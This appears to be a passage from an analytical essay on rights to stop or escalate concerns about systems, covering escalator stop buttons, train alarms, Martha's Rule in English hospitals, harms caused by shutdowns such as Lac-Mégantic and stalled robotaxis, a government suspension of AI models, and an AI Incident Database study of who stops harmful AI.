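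Any effect of Queensland's repeal of the stop power on workplace deaths could be too small to distinguish from chance. Suppose a state has 50 workplace deaths a year and the stop power prevents one death in 20. Removing the power for a year and a half would add about four deaths to a total of 75, but chance alone typically moves such a total by eight or nine. Researchers could study injuries instead, which are more numerous, but the repeal may also have changed how readily workers reported them.

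In Sweden, at least, disputed stops are therefore much too rare to produce effects as large as those Morantz found. The power to stop work could still contribute to such effects in two ways that the count of disputes leaves out. Employers accept some stops without dispute, and the threat of a stop gives a manager a reason to repair the scaffold when the representative first complains. If the threat works, the most effective representatives might hardly ever order a stop, and the statistics would show only that they rarely used the power.

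Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly employers fix similar hazards where representatives can and cannot stop the work. Repairs are far more common than deaths, and data on them depend much less on whether an injured worker dares to report. Sweden and Britain differ in too many other ways for a simple comparison, but researchers could make a closer one in Australia, between work groups whose representative has completed the training and those whose representative is still waiting for a place on the course.

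## Usage records: stops and alarms open to the public

Anyone riding an escalator can stop it, train passengers can raise an alarm, and hospital patients in England can call in a second team of clinicians. These people don't help run the systems or earn wages from them, so their behaviour is better evidence of how outsiders would use stop rights than records from factories and oil rigs.

### Riders who passed the stop button

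Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez, drawing on press reports and surveillance video, recounts that riders went past him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked stop button. An employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

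Braddish's *Escalator accident* reports that more than a dozen people walked past without pressing the stop button. If each of 13 people had a 50% chance of pressing it, the chance that none of them would is about 1 in 8,000. Their real chance of pressing it was probably far lower than 50%, but the case became news because nobody acted, so it can't show how riders usually behave.

Two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly and moved on. They had seen that he needed help, and pulling at him took more effort than pressing a button would have. So the effort of acting, which is central to the volunteer's dilemma, doesn't explain why they didn't press the button. They may not have known that it was there or that they were allowed to use it. But everyone knows how to phone for help, and the first call came only after about twenty minutes, so some of the others probably didn't recognise an emergency.

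After the video came out in mid-May, the MBTA began using station screens to tell riders where the stop buttons were and urge them to press one in an emergency, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. In June, after an escalator caught another person's loose clothing, passers-by pressed the stop button and rescuers freed the person unhurt, the City of Cambridge reports. On 31 July it happened at Davis again, to a woman who fell and hurt her hand. This time a fellow rider pressed the button, Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports.

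That is encouraging but weak evidence that the campaign worked. If riders pressed the button in half of all such accidents, with or without announcements, one failure followed by two successes would happen one time in eight. More people may also have learned about the button from news of McCluskey's death than from the screens. The rider who acted in July was just ahead of the woman, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), whereas most people who passed McCluskey found him already lying there.

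Pressing the button can injure other riders, because the escalator stops with a jolt. Someone carrying a suitcase down a crowded escalator could fall onto the people below. If one stop in 1,000 killed a rider, pressing would still be right whenever the chance of saving a life was above 0.1%. That would rule out pranks but easily justify a stop when a man is lying at the foot of a moving escalator.

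### Bystanders on camera

Perez treats the Davis case as unusual, citing *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), in which Philpot and colleagues examined CCTV footage of more than 200 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

Diekmann's model predicts the opposite, but the laboratory experiments found the same pattern as the camera footage. In the footage, somebody usually steps into a street fight despite the risk of getting hurt, which answers one objection to the experiments, that the volunteers risked only a few euros.

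Fights, however, are loud and easy to recognize, and a bystander can try to calm one without equipment. On an escalator, the effective response is to find the stop button, which a willing helper may not think to do. Two riders at Davis pulled at McCluskey, but this did not help him because the escalator was not stopped. Davis would still count as a success if any attempt to help counted as intervening.

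### From brake handle to alarm

On older British trains, pulling the passenger alarm applied the brakes wherever the train was. That could strand a train with a fire or a heart attack on board in a tunnel, out of reach of firefighters and ambulances. Railways therefore moved to the current alarms, which give passengers only an escalation right between stations, so that the driver can carry on to a platform. The alarm still stops a train that is at a platform or just leaving it, when a closing door may have caught someone's coat.

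The change makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the train stops where people can get off and staff can investigate. It also means passengers depend on the driver to understand the alarm and respond sensibly. That dependence is worth accepting for a fire in a tunnel, where stopping immediately would be wrong even though the danger is real.

Some passengers misuse the alarms. Greater Anglia, which runs trains between London and the east of England, counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, or one every 40 hours. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each. British railways add up the lateness of every train an incident affects, so a typical malicious activation might delay one train by several minutes and a few trains behind it by less.

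These figures are small relative to the number of passengers. Greater Anglia's passengers make about 80 million journeys a year, which would mean one malicious alarm for every 365,000 journeys. If the delayed trains carried 200 people each, the pranks added about 0.6 seconds per journey on average. Even if only a million people used the trains, at most about one in 4,600 of them was a culprit, well below the one in 1,000 assumed in the earlier example of a malicious holder. But a system with enough users still gets malicious stops regularly, as expected from that example.

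A few days may have been much worse than the average, which also leaves out people who pulled the alarm by mistake. Cameras and the threat of prosecution presumably keep the number down. An online stop button for anonymous users would have neither, and one person could press it thousands of times.

### An alarm that nobody seems to answer

On 25 August 2013, smoke and a burning smell entered a London Underground train as it was leaving Holland Park station. A passenger used an alarm, the train stopped, and other passengers then used more alarms. In the four minutes before the driver opened the doors, 13 people, some of them children, climbed out through the gaps between carriages. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that fear spread because passengers perceived little or no response from the driver and could see no staff on the platform.

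A similar but larger incident happened at Clapham Common on 5 May 2023. A passenger raised the alarm because of a burning smell, and the train stopped with its front carriages in the tunnel and the rest beside the platform. About 100 of some 500 passengers got themselves out, some by breaking windows.

In both cases the alarm did what it was designed to do. The trouble was that the halt left frightened people shut in with what they took to be a fire, and nobody told them what would happen next. Climbing out over the gap above the track was then probably more dangerous than staying on board. (A halted train can bring other dangers, such as rolling away.)

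A passenger who raises an alarm and hears nothing can't tell whether the driver is dealing with the problem or never received the alarm. Suppose one alarm in 100 fails to reach the driver. If drivers answer half of the alarms they receive within 30 seconds, a passenger who has heard nothing by then faces only about a 2% chance that the alarm failed. If drivers answer 99% of them in that time, the chance is about 50%. Reli
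able drivers therefore reassure almost every passenger, but the few who get no answer have good reason to try something else. An operator that promises a quick reply needs a backup, such as a control room that answers when the driver is busy.

A person who presses an escalator's stop button sees the steps stop, but someone who stops a software agent may see nothing change, since much of its work happens out of sight. Without a confirmation, they might try to stop it again or break its connections themselves.

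### Calling in a different medical team

Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after hospital staff failed to respond to her family's concerns about her worsening condition. A coroner ruled in 2023 that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier. English hospitals began introducing Martha's Rule in May 2024. Patients and relatives who have spoken to the ward team and still feel nobody is listening can phone for a rapid review by a different team. Staff can call as well. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* explains that staff must ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse.

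The call is an escalation right, since the second team may leave the treatment unchanged. As at St. Paul's Hospital in Saskatoon, the ward cannot dismiss the concern on its own.

Patients, relatives and staff had made more than 19,000 Martha's Rule calls by July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The July figure works out to about one call every four days at each of 221 hospital sites. English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month, so there was roughly one call for every 900 admissions.

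*Patient and family activated escalation systems* (Déom, Welch and Vindrola-Padros, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of such schemes from several countries. Patients and families made few direct calls, which were a small part of the response teams' work. Before the schemes began, hospital staff had expected many more calls and extra pressure on already stretched services. Use has also been low so far in English emergency departments, where seven hospital trusts tried Martha's Rule between September 2025 and March 2026. They received 69 calls, about ten per trust, and didn't need additional clinical staff. Some of those calls led to urgent surgery or intensive care.

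### How many calls were unnecessary

NHS England has no category for unfounded calls, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Between September 2024 and May 2026, the 16,160 calls ended as follows:

| What the call concerned | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid worsening, and staff changed the treatment | 2,965 | 18% |
| Rapid worsening, but the treatment stayed the same | 2,021 | 13% |
| Another clinical problem, such as delayed medicine or tests | 4,208 | 26% |
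| Communication or plans for discharge | 4,107 | 25% |
| Anything else | 2,859 | 18% |

The share of unnecessary calls was 82% if only a change of treatment for a worsening patient justifies a call, and about 18% if any problem with care or communication does. The stricter standard is the better guide to a stop right, because a badly explained discharge plan is not a reason to halt a ward.

Even by the stricter standard, the calls look worthwhile. Staff changed the treatment of a worsening patient after about one call in five or six, and moved the patient to more intensive or specialist care after one in 24. If a review takes two clinicians an hour, they spend about 49 hours on reviews for each such move. A hospital would probably consider that time well spent if even a small share of the moves saved a life. But if each call had automatically halted treatment, most of the halts would have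 interrupted care that needed no change.

Patients and relatives made more unnecessary calls than staff, as one would expect from people who know less about medicine. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports that, up to March 2026, 60% of calls from staff were about rapid worsening, compared with 29% of calls from relatives and 20% from patients. But patients and relatives called so much more often that they made 73% of all calls about rapid worsening.

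They also seem to notice things that don't show up in the hospital's measurements. Nurses combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature into an early warning score, and a high score triggers a review. NHS England had earlier scores for 2,255 of the calls about rapid worsening made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of these cases the score was too low to trigger a review, and in 1,248 of those 1,816, staff went on to change the treatment or move the patient. Some of the callers were staff, but most were relatives, who know how the patient normally looks and behaves. This is good evidence for giving a role to people who see a system from a different perspective.

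The figures are much weaker evidence that Martha's Rule has saved a particular number of lives. A nurse or doctor might have noticed the same patient an hour later, whatever the score, and the figures include no comparable hospitals without the rule. A three-year national research programme on the rule began in July 2026.

The share of calls that identify a worsening patient has fallen as more people call. NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha's Rule in first 16 months* (2026) reports a share of 34% up to December 2025. Subtracting its totals from those up to May 2026 leaves 6,041 calls over five months, about 25% of which concerned rapid worsening. The number of such calls still rose, from an average of 216 a month to 306. People may be calling on weaker suspicions as they hear about the scheme, and the hospitals that joined later may also differ from the first ones.

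### Patients and relatives who do not call

Many people cannot use the right because they have never heard of it. *Patient and relative understanding of Martha's Rule* (Jeffrey, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 168 patients and relatives at a hospital in North Wales, where a similar service had existed for more than two years. The hospital had advertised the service widely, but 93% of respondents did not know about it.

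If awareness is nearly as low in England, many people with good reason to call are not calling. Hospitals could probably cope if they did, because even if calls from patients and relatives tripled, each English site would receive only about one every day and a half.

Patients and families who know about the service often still hesitate to use it. In 16 of the studies that Déom and colleagues reviewed, they described anxiety, powerlessness or frustration about speaking up. They worried about seeming rude, burdening busy staff and suffering reprisals. A patient depends on the ward team for care and usually can't leave, so retaliation is a serious threat even though no wages are at stake. This weakens the earlier suggestion that outsiders hold back less than workers do, though it should still be true of people who, like most escalator riders, have no continuing relationship with the operator.

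In three studies, staff chose whom to tell about the service partly by how stressed or unwell people seemed, or by whether they might use it inappropriately. Even when well meant, this lets the people whose judgement a call would question decide who can make one. Opening the service to more patients does not guarantee more calls. At a London hospital trust, calls fell after the service expanded, and maternity patients made none in its first two months in maternity, according to Imperial College Health Partners' *Embedding Martha's Rule at LNWUH*.

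Staff in several countries also worried that confident, educated families would use these services most. The English figures don't support this, at least for income and neighbourhood. Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25.8% of calls about rapid worsening but only 21.3% of hospital care. For the least deprived fifth, the shares were 14.5% and 18.2%. This does not prove that access is equal, because poorer patients may be sicker and the first hospitals to adopt the rule may serve poorer areas.

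Across escalators, trains and hospitals, needless use is far easier to count than missed use. Train companies log pranks and hospitals log calls, but nobody logs the relative who went home worried and said nothing. In the known cases, missed interventions did much more harm. A prank on a Greater Anglia train causes 19 minutes of delay and a needless review takes some of a clinician's time, whereas Steven McCluskey and Martha Mills died after others failed to act on their behalf. Open access looks safe partly because designers have limited what an outsider can do. The balance of harm could be quite different if any passenger could still halt a train in a tunnel, or any visitor could switch off a ventilator.

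How staff respond to one call also affects whether people make another. *Exploring anticipated barriers to engagement with Martha's Rule* reports that low trust in how staff will respond can put people off using the rule. Some of its interviewees had met rude or abusive staff. The later studies in the review by Déom and colleagues often reported slow or uncertain responses after a call. A hospital that responds badly may therefore receive fewer calls, and its managers could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in care.

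## Accident reports: harm caused by stopping

An escalator that stops suddenly can make riders fall, but the danger is usually over once it is still. A chemical plant, a freight train or a fleet of driverless cars can become more dangerous after it stops, sometimes after whoever stopped it has left.

### Shutting a plant down in order

Many chemical reactions give off heat, so a reactor that runs one needs cooling water as well as a feed of raw material and a stirrer. Operators typically shut it down by closing the feed and keeping the stirrer and cooling on until the material inside has finished reacting. Cutting all the power at once stops the cooling while the reaction continues. Suppose the contents then warm by 4°C a minute, and the reaction runs out of control at 60°C above its normal temperature. The operators have at most 15 minutes to restore the cooling, and probably less, because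 reactions speed up as they get hotter. After that, the vessel may burst or release toxic gas.

Engineers therefore build the order into the plant. Perez describes several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms, sensors and valves shut the plant down automatically when a reading crosses a set limit, and relief valves and containment deal with whatever gets past both. Designers commonly make the automatic layer move the plant to its safe state if that layer loses power or its signal. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They found it only because it had accidentally set off a shutdown. Because the controllers had a safe state to fall back on, the unplanned shutdown exposed the attack instead of causing a disaster.

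The international machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop because cutting the power immediately can be dangerous. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. Cutting the power immediately is fine for a small drill, but a crane that lifts scrap steel with an electromagnet would drop its load. A heavy spinning drum can coast for minutes without power, although its motor could brake it in seconds.

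The designer decides which kind of stop the button starts, so someone who knows nothing about the machine can set off a careful stop sequence with one press.

### Lac-Mégantic

At about 10:50 p.m. on 5 July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stopped for the night at Nantes, Quebec, on a slope about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, the engineer, who was working alone, set the hand brakes on seven vehicles and shut down four of the five locomotives. The engineer left the lead locomotive running, and its engine drove a compressor that supplied the air brakes.

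Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train by themselves. The engineer tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test showed only that the two together were enough. The *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* concluded that without the air brakes the train would have needed at least 17 hand brakes and possibly 26.

The lead locomotive had run badly all the way and was giving off thick smoke. When a taxi came for the engineer at about 11:30, the taxi driver noticed oil drops landing on the windscreen and questioned leaving the locomotive in that condition. The engineer answered that the company knew and had agreed to leave it. Ten minutes later, someone called the emergency number to report a fire on the train.

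Firefighters used the emergency fuel cut-off, which put out the fire and shut down the engine. They then switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both steps followed the railway's instructions. The company tried but failed to reach an employee who knew locomotives, and sent a track foreman with no background in operating them. The firefighters and the foreman discussed the train's condition with the rail traffic controller, then left.

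With no engine running, nothing replaced the air that leaked from the brakes. The pressure fell by about one pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to trigger the automatic brakes. At about 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic about 15 minutes later, spilling about six million litres of oil. The fire and explosions killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings.

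The locomotive was on fire, so the firefighters did not make a false stop, but they did not know that the engine was helping to hold the train on the hill. Anyone who stops a system from outside is likely to be in the same position, because it is easier to see what a running system does than what it prevents.

Consulting an expert did not help either. The controller on duty was a qualified locomotive engineer who had secured trains at Nantes, but the train's engineer had reported that it was secure, so the controller presumably saw no need for a running engine. Starting one of the other four locomotives or setting more hand brakes would probably have held the train, and there was time to do either. Because the leak was slow, the stop looked successful while people who could have corrected it were still there.

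The board identified 18 causes and contributing factors, including a makeshift engine repair and poor training. The shutdown would have been harmless if enough hand brakes had been set, so the case does not show that shutting off an engine is reckless. According to Perez, the Canadian regulator focused its response on keeping stopped trains in place. Among other measures, it prohibited railways from leaving locomotives unattended on main track while coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

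### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that staff fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks.

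A modest overload can produce long waits. Suppose 20 remote workers each need a minute per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. At 1,000 requests an hour, few cars wait long. At 1,500, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After two hours, a new request has 600 others ahead of it, and the car waits half an hour.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. San Francisco's county transportation authority, the SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency crews. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In one case Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city.

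The figure of 1,500 may be the number of stalls rather than the number of cars, since Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car. Without those numbers, the city can't tell whether Waymo would handle another power cut any better.

Nobody ordered these stops. Each car waited because its software was uncertain, which is reasonable for one car at a dark junction. When hundreds of cars do this on the same evening, they block roads that ambulances need, so a safe state for one car is not necessarily safe for a fleet. Waymo later paused the service deliberately, directing the cars to pull over and park and then bringing them back to its depots in waves, much as operators shut down the parts of an industrial plant in order.

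A member of the public who stops a single robotaxi may hold up a street for a few minutes. The incident suggests that if they had the power to stop the whole fleet wherever it happened to be, using it would probably cause the same kind of gridlock, even without a power cut.

### An order against some users that cut off everyone

The US government's order of 12 June 2026 covered two Anthropic models. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations working on cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told the government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at Anthropic, that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the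 threat. The formal order arrived early that evening, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those Anthropic employed. It therefore covered most of the world, and the people cut off unintentionally were Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company might have built one if it had been given a few weeks' notice.

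When access to Fable ended, developers found automated work stopped partway through, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fable had been available to the public for only three days, so few firms can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Withdrawing a model that thousands of firms had used for a year, with no close substitute, could do much more damage.

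Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a limited group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms to follow as soon as possible.

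In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had reported. The classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before, so the service users got back was slightly less convenient than the one they had lost.

Whether this was a false stop is still in dispute. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the problem seriously and pausing access itself. The government disclosed no specific finding, so outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's account of the evidence.

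### When an AI service goes down

AI services fail by accident far more often than governments order them to stop, and customers lose access either way. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis by the network measurement company Ookla of problems reported by US users between January 2025 and April 2026. Ookla counted a day as bad for a service if it received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, bad days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, including 39 for Claude.

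These figures probably exaggerate how much reliability declined. Claude received almost no reports until mid-2025, which kept its median low, so some of its bad days may reflect a growing number of users. Still, a firm that relied on Claude early in 2026 had good reason to plan for interruptions.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days. Participants postponed or abandoned some tasks and accepted lower standards in others. One adjusted schedules or worked overtime because finding materials took much longer. Some also understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

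Six of the ten were students, and all of them knew when the four days would begin and end. One said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. The study therefore left out situations where an unexpected stop would do the most harm.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 affected many more people, but researchers disagree about its effect on productivity. *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI* compared 36,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. In the days after the ban, less experienced Italians produced more and better work, while experienced developers' overall output hardly changed. *Beyond Code* (2025), which studied about 88,000 developers over a longer period, estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. The longer period may explain part of the difference, because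 people can put off a difficult job for a few days but not indefinitely. In any case, the ban came only months after ChatGPT's release, before many organisations had built it into their work.

None of this research follows an organisation through an outage, so it doesn't show what happens to a hospital or an insurer whose AI agents halt with hundreds of cases open. Individuals can often do a task more slowly by hand, but an organisation that has cut the staff who used to do the work may not be able to.

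Firms may plan to switch to another provider, as many did in June 2026. If three services were each down 1% of the time, independently, all three would be down together for only about 30 seconds a year. On 3 September 2026, however, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*). The providers identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The overlap may have been a coincidence, but services can also fail together because they share cloud infrastructure or because customers leaving one failing service overload the next.

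### What makes a stop dangerous

A stop is most likely to cause serious harm when the system has no safe state, the stop covers too much, nothing can take over the work, or nobody has worked out how to restart. The grounding of the Boeing 787 in January 2013, after two battery incidents, is a useful comparison because the US aviation regulator told airlines what they had to fix before the aircraft could fly again.

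| | Safe state | Scope | Fallback | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lac-Mégantic | None without a running engine or more hand brakes | The only engine still running | Too few hand brakes | Nobody started another engine |
| Robotaxis | Standing still, which is unsafe for a whole fleet in traffic | Many cars at once | Moving cars by hand | Remote staff, who fell behind |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unclear for work in progress | Every user | Older models and rivals | Negotiated case by case |
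| Boeing 787 | Aircraft on the ground | One aircraft type | Other aircraft | Modify the battery by an approved method |

The loss from a stop depends on its scope, the fallback and the restart time, and the effects of these three factors multiply. Suppose a stop affects 1,000 people who each lose 100 a day, and restarting takes three days. The total loss is 300,000. A fallback that does 80% of the work reduces the loss to 60,000, and restarting within one day reduces it to 20,000. If the stop also covers only the ten people whose cases are in doubt, the loss is 200.

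The harm from a broad stop can also outlast it. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months, including on rigs that had shown no fault. A court blocked the suspension, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", and the government issued another. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, drilling permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill itself probably caused some of that decline, but rigs that move to another continent don't return as soon as a ban ends.

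Fallbacks matter most when people can't wait. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity away from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent would be right, but the plants would take days to recover, and people would have no other supply in the meantime. Someone would have to arrange emergency water as well as stop the agent. A bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026, so a country could realistically lose that much of its supply at once.

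A missing safe state is a different kind of problem, because even a brief, narrow stop can then cause a disaster. In the earlier example, a stop cost 10,000 and could prevent a harm of 1,000,000, so stopping was worthwhile once the danger reached 1%. If one stop in 1,000 also sets off an accident costing 50 million, the expected cost of stopping rises by 50,000 and the right threshold becomes 6%. Someone outside the system who sees the danger but doesn't know about the possible accident will still stop at 1%. If designers make the button run a shutdown sequence that makes such accidents 100 times rarer, the right threshold falls back to about 1%, which the outsider already uses without extra training.

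## Incident data and legal texts: who can stop an AI system today

Harmful AI systems usually keep running, and the robotaxis in San Francisco and the models that Anthropic withdrew were exceptions. Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harms and near misses involving AI, and found no stop in 80% of the incidents.

The May 2026 version of the database held 1,480 incidents. Perez developed the coding rules on 80 of them, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex code the other 1,400 independently. The models coded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez excluded 187 of these 1,400 incidents because AI had played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

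In 972 of these, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm is over does not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counted the incident as one with no stop. Some of the 972 harms were presumably over before anyone could have acted.

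The remaining 241 incidents ended in a stop:

| Who or what stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as the developer | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A cutoff inside the system itself | 32 | 13% |

Built-in cutoffs, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the rarest kind of stop. A more typical stop came in 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch after it began producing racist posts.

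### Stops that affected people may have started

The table shows only who carried out each stop. Perez's coding form also had a place for who triggered it, but Perez did not score those answers separately, so there is no count of stops triggered by affected people.

Cases where affected people stopped an AI system are most likely to be found among court orders, since somebody has to bring the case, and works councils have won some orders of this kind. Courts stopped the system in only 3.4% of all incidents. The share stopped by affected people could be lower, because prosecutors and public bodies also sue, or higher, because a company may withdraw a product when the people it has hurt complain enough.

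The database is even less informative about brittleness, because it collects harms in which an AI system played a part and would rarely include a needless stop that cut people off from a working service. A stop also counted as feasible even if it would have done more harm than it prevented. The data can therefore show how often stops are missing, but not how many false stops a wider right would add.

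### Missing powers and missing technology

Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody already had a switch or a legal power and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody was in a position to make one, because legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its racial skew and defendants challenged it, but no institution had the job of suspending it. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is an example of missing technology, because the car's cameras could not distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

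The pattern changes with how independently the system acts. The figures for unused stops below come from subtracting Perez's other counts from the totals:

| | Not agentic | Assists a human decision | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Stopped | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| Someone could have stopped it but did not | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Legal authority missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
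| Technology missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |

Perez emphasises the last two rows, where the balance reverses for agentic systems. A new legal right would have achieved little in those 30 cases, because the systems had no stop control. The row above them matters more for stop rights, because in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents without a stop (57%), someone had the means to stop the system and left it running. Giving the same means to the people at risk might have helped if that person was the operator, but if it was a bystander who failed to notice the danger, more bystanders might have missed it too.

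"Agentic" here covers any system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, including driverless cars and patrolling robots. Of the 30 agentic cases in which technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. Six cases are too few to show what usually goes wrong with software agents, such as those that read email or handle insurance claims.

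Driverless vehicles may also explain why agentic systems were stopped more often. Perez found that the difference remained after accounting for the type of harm, but did not establish the reason. A company that tests driverless cars on public roads commonly needs a permit, which a regulator can suspend, as California did with Pony.ai's in 2021. Software agents generally need no permit, so they may not be stopped as often as the vehicles.

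### How reliable the coding is

The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Because "no stop" was so common, two coders who picked answers at random, in the same proportions as the models, would have agreed on what stopped the system about 63% of the time. The models' 80% agreement was 46% of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement. The equivalent figure for feasibility was only 32%. In the last trial run of the rules, two coders scored 77% on this measure for what stopped the system, so the full set of incidents was evidently harder to code.

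Perez previewed the models' disagreements in 200 incidents, then set the rules for settling disagreements before applying them. Where no other rule decided a case, Perez chose the answer less favourable to the article's argument. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in five.

The 80% figure is fairly robust to these problems. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically and that needed no correction, 83% had no stop.

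The split between legal and technical gaps is much less certain. Perez classes harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because victims mainly lack a law that makes someone remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. These cases could reasonably count as technical gaps instead, since nobody can reliably screen out such content before it appears. Moving all 249 would cut the legal share from 80% to 41%. Perez tested moving only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement, which lowers the share to 68%.

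All the figures also depend on what people report. A stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news. If 1,000 such stops went unrecorded, the real share of incidents with a stop would be 56%, not 20%.

### Seven laws that can halt something

Perez also surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping:

| Law | Who can or must halt | What they halt |
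|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The overseer, deployer and provider; regulators can order a system off the market | The system, its use or its sale |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers after a serious incident; state agencies | The system |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The system |
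| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister, after finding a violation | The operator's provision of the system |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | The provider; regulators | Illegal content or the service |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | The provider, after a major security threat; regulators | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider, by revoking a licence; public lawyers can sue | One licensee's use |

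Seven out of 40 slightly exaggerates the scarcity, because 13 of the other 33 are similar state laws on companion chatbots. Counting those as one would make it seven out of 28. But none of the seven lets a person order a halt to a system that harms them. The Chinese measures of 2026 require a provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, but Perez does not count this requirement because the service keeps running for everyone else.

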